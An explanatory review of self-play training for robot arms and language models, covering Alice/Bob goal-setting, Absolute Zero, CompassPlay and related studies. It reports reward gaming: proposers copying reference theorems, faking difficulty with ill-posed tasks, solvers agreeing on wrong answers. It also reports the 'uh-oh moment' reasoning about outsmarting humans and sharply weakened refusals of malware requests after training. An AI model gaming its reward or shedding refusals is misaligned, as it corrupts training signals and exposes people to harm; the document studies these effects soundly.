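| 1 | Slides both blocks to new spots | Places both | 1 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| 2 | Slides and turns both blocks | Places one, knocks it away, puts it back, places the other | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| 3 | Stacks the blocks somewhere else | Places the bottom block, then runs out of time | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |
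| 4 | Slides both blocks out of the camera's view | No turn; counts as a failure | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Knocks a block off the table | No turn; the goal is invalid | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 | 15 |

Alice earns the most when Bob fails early. If we ignore a small discount on later rewards, she earns 30 points for five valid goals inside the placement area if Bob fails the first, 10 if he fails only the last, and 5 if he solves them all. After his first failure, even a trivially easy goal earns her 6 points.

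Unlike in 2017, Alice's reward didn't depend on how long each side took. OpenAI's team also tried a time-based reward, and performance was very similar. To keep training stable and prevent forgetting, Alice and Bob played against past versions of each other in 20% of games.

### Why every goal has a solution

Alice and Bob have identical arms and start from the same layout, so Bob can reach Alice's goal by repeating her movements, and he has more time than she does. For later goals in an episode, this guarantee is probably only approximate, because Bob seems to start each one from the layout he produced for the previous goal, which may differ from Alice's by as much as the success test allows.

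Even an achievable goal can be too hard for Bob to reach by luck, so OpenAI's team also trained Bob on Alice's solution to each goal, a method they named Alice Behavioral Cloning.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate a recording of states and actions by making it more likely to choose the recorded action in each recorded state. Alice's policy doesn't take a goal as an input, so her recording doesn't contain one. The program therefore inserts her final layout as the goal at every step, which is hindsight relabelling applied to the attempt of a policy other than the one being trained. This turns the recording into a successful attempt to reach that layout.

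Bob imitates Alice only on goals he failed to reach. Alice may have reached her final layout by accident or by a clumsy route, and copying her could spoil a better method that Bob already has. In the pseudocode, the failed goals include those Alice set after Bob's first failure, even though he never tried them, so some of the recordings may show him things he could already do.

Bob's training minimises the sum of two losses, one from reinforcement learning and one from imitation:

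L = L_RL + 0.5·L_ABC

L_ABC = −E[clip(π_B(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g), 0.8, 1.2)]

Here a is the action Alice took, π_B is Bob's policy as training changes it, and π_old is his policy when the program collected the recording. The fraction measures how much more likely Bob has become to do what Alice did. The clip function replaces any value above 1.2 with 1.2 and any value below 0.8 with 0.8. If Bob's old policy chose Alice's action 10% of the time, the loss falls as that chance rises to 12%, then stays flat, so training on the recording no longer raises it. The usual imitation loss, −log π_B, has no such limit, and OpenAI's team found that it sometimes changed Bob's policy so sharply that learning became unstable.

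They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without imitation, Bob failed completely on every test task. Without clipping, he was slightly slower to learn lifting and stacking, and his learning was somewhat unstable. When he also imitated Alice on goals he had solved, learning to flip blocks became noticeably unstable. Using one goal per episode instead of five made learning much slower.

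### What Bob learned to do

The researchers designed the test tasks by hand and kept them out of training. Bob quickly learned all four tasks with one or two blocks: pushing blocks to their targets, flipping them so that each labelled face pointed the right way, holding one in the air, and stacking two.

For comparison, the team trained policies directly on a mixture of the four tasks. With no curriculum, the policy made no progress. A second version started with nearby targets and a loose test for rotation, then made both harder, and learned only to push and flip a single block. A third, which gradually added more lifting and stacking goals, learned nothing. Combining the two curricula still didn't produce a policy that could lift or stack.

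These policies had no demonstrations to imitate. Since self-play without imitation also failed completely, the comparison doesn't show that Alice chose better goals than the human-designed curricula did. The demonstrations that came with her goals may account for most of the difference.

Separate evidence suggests that Alice's goals got harder. In a two-block setup, OpenAI's team paired Alices and Bobs from different stages of training. Later Alices tended to set goals that Bob solved less often, and later Bobs solved more of the goals set by the same Alice. Alice also found goals the team had not planned, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm. Videos on the project page for *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* show the policy using friction to move objects.

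The larger version trained on up to ten randomly chosen objects, with camera images as an extra input. It used 256 GPUs per policy, compared with one in the block experiments. The table gives Bob's success rates over 100 trials per task, with objects that were not used in training.

| Test task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Push 1, 3, 5 or 8 blocks | 100%, 99%, 97%, 96% |
| Lift one block, with 1 or 3 on the table | 100%, 99% |
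| Stack 2, 3 or 4 blocks | 100%, 66%, 0% |
| Push 1, 3, 5 or 8 household objects | 98%, 93%, 84%, 47% |
| Lift one household object, with 1 or 3 on the table | 82%, 64% |
| Set a table with a plate and cutlery | 100% |
| Assemble a seven-piece tangram | 99% |
| Stand five dominoes in a curve | 96% |
| Place four chess pieces beside a board | 94% |
| Build a rainbow from 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 pieces | 76%, 52%, 23%, 19%, 9% |
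| Trap two balls with four cylinders | 28% |

The tangram and the table setting are easier than they sound because the goal gives the target position of every piece, so Bob doesn't have to solve the puzzle or know where a fork belongs. He does worse when the order of the moves matters, as in a tall stack, or when objects roll or have concave shapes. The results are still impressive for a policy that had practised only on Alice's goals.

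All training and testing took place in simulation, where resetting the table for Bob is easy. The team left physical robots to future work.

### Achievable does not mean acceptable

Alice's demonstration proves that the robot can produce a layout, but not that anyone would want it. If one of the objects were a full glass of water, Alice could turn it upside down, and the program would accept the goal because the glass had moved and was still on the table. Bob would then earn points for turning over his own glass. Imitation also trains Bob to copy Alice's movements, so if she flipped a block by slamming the gripper into it, he would become more likely to do the same.

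People decided that objects should stay on the table and within the placement area, and wrote both judgements into Alice's game, although the abstract describes Alice's goals as discovered "without any human priors". Their stated reasons concern training rather than damage. A goal off the table might be tricky to solve, and the camera may not see objects outside a restricted area.

The rule against objects on the floor is also stricter than the rule against goals outside the placement area. If a goal has an object on the floor, Alice gets no points for it and the episode ends. If a goal is outside the placement area, she only loses 3 points. She still nets 3 points if Bob fails that goal, compared with 1 point for an ordinary goal that he solves. If Bob always fails outside the area, and each goal is considered separately, Alice averages more points by going outside whenever Bob solves over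 60% of her goals inside it. The paper doesn't report how often she set goals outside the area.

Even the stricter rule takes effect only after Alice has acted. When a plate falls in a simulator, the program resets the scene, but a real plate would already be broken. A setter that proposes goals by carrying them out therefore needs limits on its actions as well as on its goals.

### Reusable skills and a real arm (2024)

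Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, used self-play only to prepare Bob for other tasks. They built his policy from four smaller policies, or primitives, and a gating network that combines them:

π(a | s, g) ∝ π₁(a | s)^w₁ · π₂(a | s)^w₂ · π₃(a | s)^w₃ · π₄(a | s)^w₄

Each primitive receives information about the robot and the object but not the goal. The gating network also receives the goal, and it sets the weights w₁ to w₄. A primitive with a weight of zero has no influence. After self-play, the researchers froze the primitives and trained a new gating network for each test task.

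OpenAI also changed Alice's incentives. Alice and Bob moved a single cube, and a valid goal had to lie in a workspace 35 centimetres across in each direction. Alice got the 5 points for Bob's failure only if her goal was valid, so she could no longer earn them by setting a goal outside the workspace.

In simulation, the new method moved the cube past a wall in 98% of attempts, while a Bob trained only by self-play never did. With the target inside a box, the new method succeeded in 98% of attempts and the self-play Bob in 27%. With the gripper locked shut, the new method reached only 52%, because its primitives favoured grasping, while a policy trained from scratch with hindsight relabelling reached 92%. In a slightly larger area with no obstacle, the self-play Bob reached 94% and the new method 83%.

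Jansonnie and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm without further training. The policy for the larger area again succeeded 83% of the time, over 103 trials. The success rate of the policy for the wall dropped to 59%, measured over 36 trials.

The policies tended to press the gripper against the table. The researchers added a limit that kept it slightly above the surface, which they describe as strictly necessary for running the robot safely. They also built the real wall out of cardboard in case the arm hit it, which sometimes happened. They attribute this behavior to the sparse reward, which "only encourages success without safety considerations". The workspace rule limited where Alice could leave the cube, but not how hard either arm could push on the table.

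### Robot tasks proposed in words (2025–2026)

Several recent systems use a pretrained model to propose practice tasks, so the goals may again be impossible. *ForeRobo* (2025) picks a random object from a fixed pool and prompts GPT-4 for tasks involving it. In *Tether* (2026), a vision-language model chooses tasks from a fixed library. A goal stated in words, such as putting a bowl on a shelf, leaves the rest of the scene unspecified, whereas Alice's goals specify the position of every object. *Tether*'s success test partly addresses this by also checking whether the robot disrupted anything else.

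Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, have a language model suggest several tasks, then select the one with the highest product of two scores. One score is higher for combinations of objects and skills that the robot has rarely tried. The other is 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of the skills the task needs. It equals 1 when r is 50%, 0.36 when r is 10% or 90%, and 0 when r is 0% or 100%. Other language-model agents write the robot's control program, screen it for unsafe patterns and save successful code in a library. After practice ends, the system works only on tasks that people give it.

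On 60 simulated test tasks, the library raised a simpler agent's success rate from 23.2% to 32.3%. A library built from randomly chosen practice tasks raised it only to 24.7%, so the choice of tasks mattered. On a real arm, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

A robot's average success rate on separate skills may not predict how well it does on a task that combines them. In *RoboACE*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may close a drawer reliably but fail when it also has to put something inside. In their system, one side proposes simulated tasks that expose the robot's weaknesses, and the other revises the robot's prompts, code and tools. Before accepting a new scene, the program checks that it is stable and that the arm can reach the key points. A model then checks whether the instruction, goal and scene agree.

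These checks don't show that the whole task can be solved, so a failure in RoboACE may mean that the task was impossible. When Bob failed one of Alice's goals, her recording showed that it could be achieved.

On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered manipulation tasks, RoboACE's success rate rose from 59% to 74% during development. The robot's pretrained controller scored 60.5% on its own. On the original LIBERO tasks, RoboACE's success rate rose from 63.5% to 99%, but the controller alone scored 96.9%, so most of that gain only made up for the weakness of the initial system. Zhao and colleagues tested one development run, entirely in simulation, and compared only its first and last versions, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better practice tasks.

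## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own training tasks

In Absolute Zero, a language model writes tasks, tries to solve them, and trains on the results of both. The language models that propose robot tasks mostly stay fixed while a separate system learns from those tasks.

Language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. People usually supply the questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without them, because experts take a long time to write good questions and because a system that had surpassed people might learn little from human-written tasks. Their model started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say it could have started without one.

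### Three tasks from one program

Every task comes from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). For example, if p adds up the even numbers in a list, the input [3, 4, 10] gives the output 14. Each task hides one of these three parts, and the kind of task depends on which part is hidden.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it has to supply | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 10] | The output | The answer equals 14 |
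| Abduction | The program and 14 | An input | The program turns it into 14, so [14] also passes |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | It gives the right outputs, including on hidden examples |

The hidden examples in the induction task discourage the solver from writing a program that just lists the answers it has seen.

For deduction and abduction, the setter, here called the proposer, receives a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input, and a Python executor runs them to find the output. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The proposer never has to work out the answer itself, but every task has a solution, as Alice's goals did, because the executor has just produced one.

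The executor also checks that each program is valid. The program must run without errors, return something, give the same output on two separate runs, and avoid certain packages that could damage the Python environment. Two runs can miss a program whose output changes only occasionally, but more runs would take more computing time. Every task that passes goes into the pool for the solver to train on, even if the proposer gets no reward for it, so the reward affects only which tasks the proposer writes later.

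One network both proposes and solves tasks, with a different prompt for each role. AMIGo's teacher and student were separate networks, so training one left the other unchanged. In Absolute Zero, training the model in either role also changes how it behaves in the other. To keep either role from dominating training, the algorithm compares each reward only with the average for the same role and the same kind of task.

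### What the proposer earns

The solver attempts each new task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts, this gives the following rewards.

| Successes out of 8 | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

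The reward falls from its highest value to nothing when the single success disappears, so the proposer takes a risk by writing very hard tasks. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The subtracted term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. A task with p = 1% earns 0.07 on average, one with p = 5% earns 0.29, and one with p = 50% earns 0.50. The maximum is 0.65, at p = 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, even though the formula seems to favour the hardest solvable task. With 16 attempts, the best p would fall to 17%. By contrast, Alice earned most when Bob was certain to fail, and AMIGo's teacher earned most when the student was certain to succeed, but slowly.

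A proposal that fails the executor's checks counts as badly formatted and receives a reward of −1. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but correctly formatted one, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

### Benchmark results

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores as percentages. The last three rows show models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems.

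| Model | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

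The coding version had the best overall average of the 7B models compared, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero. It led in coding by only 0.3 points, and several models trained on mathematics problems beat it at mathematics. Its improvement in mathematics is still surprising, since it practised only on code. The coding version gained 15.2 points in mathematics and the general version gained 10.9, while models that other teams had trained on human-written coding problems gained 0.65 on average.

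The title's "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the base models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-following version, scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as the general model after Absolute Zero. Some of the tests are very small. The coding version's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 6.7% to 20%, or from two correct answers to six.

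Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when another team trained it on human-written mathematics problems. During Absolute Zero training, it also produced some alarming passages of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call "uh-oh moments".

Zhao and colleagues also tested the general 7B model with parts of the system removed. The full system's overall score was 46.8. Training on deduction tasks alone lowered it to 43.3, and hiding earlier tasks from the proposer lowered it to 43.8. When they trained only the solver and prompted the current model for tasks, the score was 45.4, so rewarding the proposer added only 1.4 points. They suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other in a shared network. Training only the solver still changed the proposer,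 because the two roles share weights.

### Does self-play add reasoning that the base model lacked?

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it now more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 100 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises the 5% to 60%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts barely increases.

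Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, used this difference to study Absolute Zero. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for the 3B and 7B coding models. The trained models did better than the base models when k was small but worse when k was large. The gap at large k was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that self-play took abilities away. But the trained models had no advantage at large k, which suggests that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

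They also argue formally that this kind of training cannot give the model solutions to which the base model assigns zero probability. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a language model assigns some probability to almost any text. A solution that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts is new for practical purposes. The measurements are more informative, but at large k a model can sometimes guess AIME answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

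The curriculum became harder as training progressed. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and had both the trained and untrained 7B models attempt each one eight times. Tasks from later in training had lower success rates and led to longer answers. The trained model adjusted its answer length to the difficulty more than the untrained one did.

Chae and colleagues tried a different reward for the proposer, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, but validation accuracy fell by 2%. Another self-play system, R-Zero, had used this formula successfully, and they suspect that its gains came from something else. They still conclude that the proposer is the critical component for improvement. Together with the earlier 1.4-point result, their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the model needs a supply of varied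 tasks, but the exact reward for writing them matters much less.

They also found that the model's outputs became less varied during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning. In the 3B model, variety fell more slowly when only the solver trained. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's throughout.

### Other ways to check the answers

Absolute Zero depends on tasks that a Python executor can check. Several later methods changed the checker to extend self-play to other kinds of tasks or to give stronger guarantees.

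*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a topic chosen by a person. The proposer writes questions on it, and the solver earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts, although the majority can be wrong. For coding, the proposer writes tests instead. *Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to general language tasks and rewards the proposer when the solver does badly. Both cover questions that a code executor could not check, but unlike Absolute Zero, neither ensures that the expected answer is right.

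*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check than ordinary tests, which run a program on only a few inputs and so can pass a wrong one. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states mathematically what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a Rust program and a proof, and a verifier called Verus accepts them only if the proof holds. Verus may reject a correct program, but it doesn't accept one that breaks the specification.

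The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires only that the returned list be in order, a program that returns an empty list also satisfies it.

The proposer in this system receives no reward. Its prompt contains examples labeled by how often the solver succeeded on them: easy (at least 80% of attempts), medium (20% to 80%), hard (below 20%) or impossible (never). The prompt then gives one of these levels as the target for a new problem. The target controls difficulty only loosely. Solvers passed 55% of attempts on the problems meant to be easy, 45% on the medium ones and 36% on the hard ones.

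Wilf and colleagues tested a 3B model that began with 274 specifications adapted from human-written problems, so its training still used human data. After self-play, it solved 25.3% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The same training without newly proposed problems resulted in a score of 11.0%. With the new problems but training on all the solver's answers, whether or not Verus had accepted them, the score was 11.3%, so the new problems barely helped without the check. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the score much less, to 23.0%.

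### CompassPlay: rewarding tasks by where they move the solver

Absolute Zero gives the proposer the same reward for two tasks with the same success rate, even though the model can learn quite different things from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for tasks likely to help the model with problems that people chose.

The method uses gradients. A model's loss on a problem is high when it gives the correct solution a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient for a proposed task and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

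η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Practice on the task should help with the reference problems if the value is positive and hurt if it is negative.

One weakness of this measure is that a task can score well just by having a large gradient. Take a model with two weights and g_ref = (3, 4). A task with g = (0.6, 0.8) points in exactly the right direction and scores 5. A task with g = (10, 0) points well away from it and scores 30. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both lists, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

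r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The well-aimed task now earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0.6. Tasks earn this reward only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at them.

In the main experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. It stayed the same throughout training, and the proposer never saw it. The solver still practised only on coding tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each method was run three times, except the one without a proposer reward, which was run once.

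| Method | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| No reward for the proposer | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward on all eight benchmarks, but the mathematics result is uncertain because CompassPlay's runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. CompassPlay also took longer to train. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The paper calls mathematics out of domain, and the practice tasks did not include it, but the reference problems that guided those tasks did.

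The second row also supports the earlier evidence about Absolute Zero's reward. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added 1.9 points in coding and none in mathematics.

A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and measures how much it improves on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while CompassPlay used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps and reached higher accuracy. The researchers had no public code for SOAR and had to change the original method in several ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

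#### A proposer that copied its reference

The same paper describes an experiment in which the proposer could see the reference. The models worked on theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The reward compared the gradient for the new theorem's proof with the gradient for the old proof.

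The simplest way to match the old gradient is to repeat the old theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. In a separate check that ignored names and spacing, 77.5% were the same theorem. The solver learned little from these proposals, even though they earned high rewards.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the two theorems. Copies fell below 0.5% of proposals in the later rounds. With this change, the system had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with a reward for difficulty. It reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method was run only once.

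### What happens without the check

The reward that encouraged copying was computed correctly from valid proofs, so a reliable checker doesn't rule out a bad incentive. But losing the checker can be much worse. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the rule for letting tasks into training from the reward for solving them, which usually go together.

A rule called the data gate admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice, but when the gate is off, anything in a readable format gets in. The solver predicts a program's output and is rewarded in one of two ways. A grounded reward compares its answer with the executor's output. A self-consistency reward depends only on agreement among 16 attempts. If 12 attempts give 7 and four give 9, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 9 earns 0.25, even if 9 is correct.

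The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. This reward also has two versions. One checks the solver's answers against the executor's output, and the other checks them against the output the proposer claimed.

Pu and colleagues ran each of seven combinations on Python programs and on a small artificial language. The artificial language has 15 operations on whole numbers, and every valid program in it has exactly one output. The table gives accuracy after training.

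| Proposer judges by | Solver earns by | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
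| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every combination learned with the gate on and collapsed with it off, whatever the rewards. The collapsed models also got worse at finding inputs and writing programs, which they hadn't practised.

In one of the two forms of collapse, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed nearly perfectly and almost none were right. The reward was then at its maximum, so it gave the solver no incentive to return to correct answers.

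When the solver was rewarded for matching the true output, the tasks caused the problem. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the arbitrary order in which Python prints a set. A solver can understand such a program perfectly and still fail to match its output. As these programs filled the pool, the reward came to depend little on whether the solver had reasoned correctly.

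Programs in the small language can't be ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers trained there with a grounded reward stayed near their starting level, and only the two that relied on agreement collapsed. The failure of every reward without the gate, which *Survive or Collapse* presents as its main finding, therefore holds only for Python. Pu and colleagues explain that the small language's interpreter already did part of what the gate does.

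#### When true answers speed up the collapse

In Python without the gate, when the solver earned its reward by agreement, the run whose proposer had access to the true outputs collapsed in fewer steps than the run whose proposer relied on its own claims. This is surprising because one would expect access to the true outputs to make a proposer safer.

Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that the informed proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. The solver therefore reaches unanimous wrong answers sooner. With the gate on, the same pair learned normally.

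This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, and both runs ended near zero. In the small language, the informed proposer's solver finished higher, at 38% against 18%. The result still shows that giving one component better information does not necessarily make the whole system more reliable.

#### How much leakage is too much?

Pu and colleagues then had the gate admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. In these runs, neither the solver's reward nor the proposer's used the ground truth.

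At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. The average score on a broader test that included other kinds of problem did not show this collapse. It was 31% before training and 33% after training at 40%.

In another run, they kept the gate shut for 150 steps and then let in 5%. Accuracy later fell to 48%, compared with 69% for the run that kept it shut throughout. Oddly, a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Late leaks may be more dangerous, or individual runs may vary a lot.

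The results may also overstate how easily Absolute Zero would collapse. Pu and colleagues give the proposer's reward as 1 minus the solver's success rate, which is highest for a task that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task.

Even so, stability in these experiments came from a gate that the model did not write. With the gate on, a solver that had no access to true answers did almost as well as one that did. The gate uses a program outside the model to ensure that each question has one definite answer, but it doesn't show the solver whether its own answer is right. The earlier result from formal proofs supports the same conclusion, since the model's new problems helped only when Verus checked the solutions.

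Even with a strict gate, the model did not keep improving indefinitely, and most of its progress came in the first 160 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver was mostly repeating old ones. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

### Faked difficulty

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skill Self-Play* that a proposer rewarded for intermediate difficulty often learns to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only seem difficult.

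Their main experiments concern tool calling, in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its details. Suppose the proposer writes "book a table for the weekend" and records Saturday as the hidden answer. A solver that picks Saturday half the time and Sunday the other half has a success rate s of 0.5. Under the reward 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, the proposer earns the maximum of 1, although the solver has learned nothing about booking tables.

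Huang and colleagues therefore set this reward to 0 if a task fails any of three checks. The task must have the right format. It must pass tests attached to a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and examples that guides the proposer. Finally, the solver's most common answer in ten attempts must match the proposer's.

The last check rejects the task if the solver's answers split evenly between Saturday and Sunday. But if the solver happens to choose Saturday six times out of ten, the task can pass and earn 0.8. The check also rejects a sound task if the solver usually makes the same mistake on it, so it may exclude some of the problems the solver could learn most from.

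Self-play with skills raised Qwen3-4B's average score on tool calling from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 64.1% for self-play without them. The difference was far greater for Ministral-3-8B, which rose from 20.7% to 63.6% with skills but stayed at 20.8% without them because it could not write valid tasks by itself. On logic puzzles, self-play without skills could not begin because the models produced no valid puzzles.

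These results show that invalid tasks can stop self-play from working, but they don't measure how often a proposer fakes difficulty to increase its reward. In the tool-calling runs, the tasks accepted without skills became too easy, with an average success rate of 70%, versus 57% for tasks written with a skill. The 70% average covers only tasks that passed the filters, so it doesn't show how many fakes the filters removed.

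Skill Self-Play also uses tests written by a copy of the original model. In each round, this copy adds about 20 new skills to the library, including their tests. Before accepting a skill, the program checks that the package is complete and that its wording differs enough from existing skills, but neither check establishes that the tests are right. A fixed program still checks the answers to logic puzzles, but for tool calling, a mistaken test could let bad tasks through. The comparison with the solver's most common answer would not catch an error that the proposer and solver share, and shared errors are quite possible because both began as the same model.

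## What self-set training does to a language model's refusals

Absolute Zero's benchmarks test whether a model gets better at coding and mathematics by training on tasks it writes itself, but not whether it still refuses requests for malware afterwards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse such requests late in its training, and further training can weaken those refusals even when the training material contains nothing harmful.

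### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, researchers send the model a fixed list of requests and usually have a second model judge the replies. The rate is easy to track during training, but it leaves out a lot about how the model responds.

A refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the model also declines, because a model that declines everything scores 100%. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm a reply could do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent on requests for malicious code before and after it built up a memory of earlier work. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, the agent neither refused nor complied in the remaining 25% of cases.

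Other tests report a safe rate, the share of replies that the judge rates as harmless. A model can pass by refusing or by giving a reply too muddled to be useful, so it may look less safe simply because it has become more competent. The safe rate also depends on the threshold. On HEx-PHI, the judge scores replies from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues count everything below 5 as safe, including replies scored 4, which contain explicitly prohibited content but don't fully give the user what they wanted.

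All of these tests begin with a request from a person. None of them measures which goals a model would set for itself.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The first warning sign came from Absolute Zero's own developers. At step 132 of training, the version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote a passage of reasoning about designing an absurdly convoluted Python function, with the stated aim of outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The developers called this an "uh-oh moment". They mention several such passages and print this one.

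A single sample shows that the model can produce such text during training, but not how often it does so or whether Llama would have written the same thing before training. The prompt probably contributed. Under its instructions, the proposer must write a program whose behaviour is hard to work out, and a "test subject" will receive the puzzle as an IQ test. That could easily lead to talk of outsmarting someone, although the prompt doesn't describe humans as less intelligent.

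The Python executor runs the proposed program and ignores the reasoning before it, so the reward did not directly favour or discourage the remark. The passage also has no bearing on refusals, because nobody had asked the model for anything harmful. The developers concluded that the method still needs oversight and acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage such a system safely.

### Absolute Zero models before and after training

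Shao and colleagues provide more systematic evidence by comparing four released Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models from which they were trained. They tested the models on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and, for the coding models only, RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malware). The first three columns show safe rates and the last shows refusal rates.

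| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small enough that each could be chance on its own, such as the 7B model's 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, a difference of 18 requests. SALAD-Bench has enough requests to rule out chance. The sharpest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model went from refusing 50 requests to refusing one.

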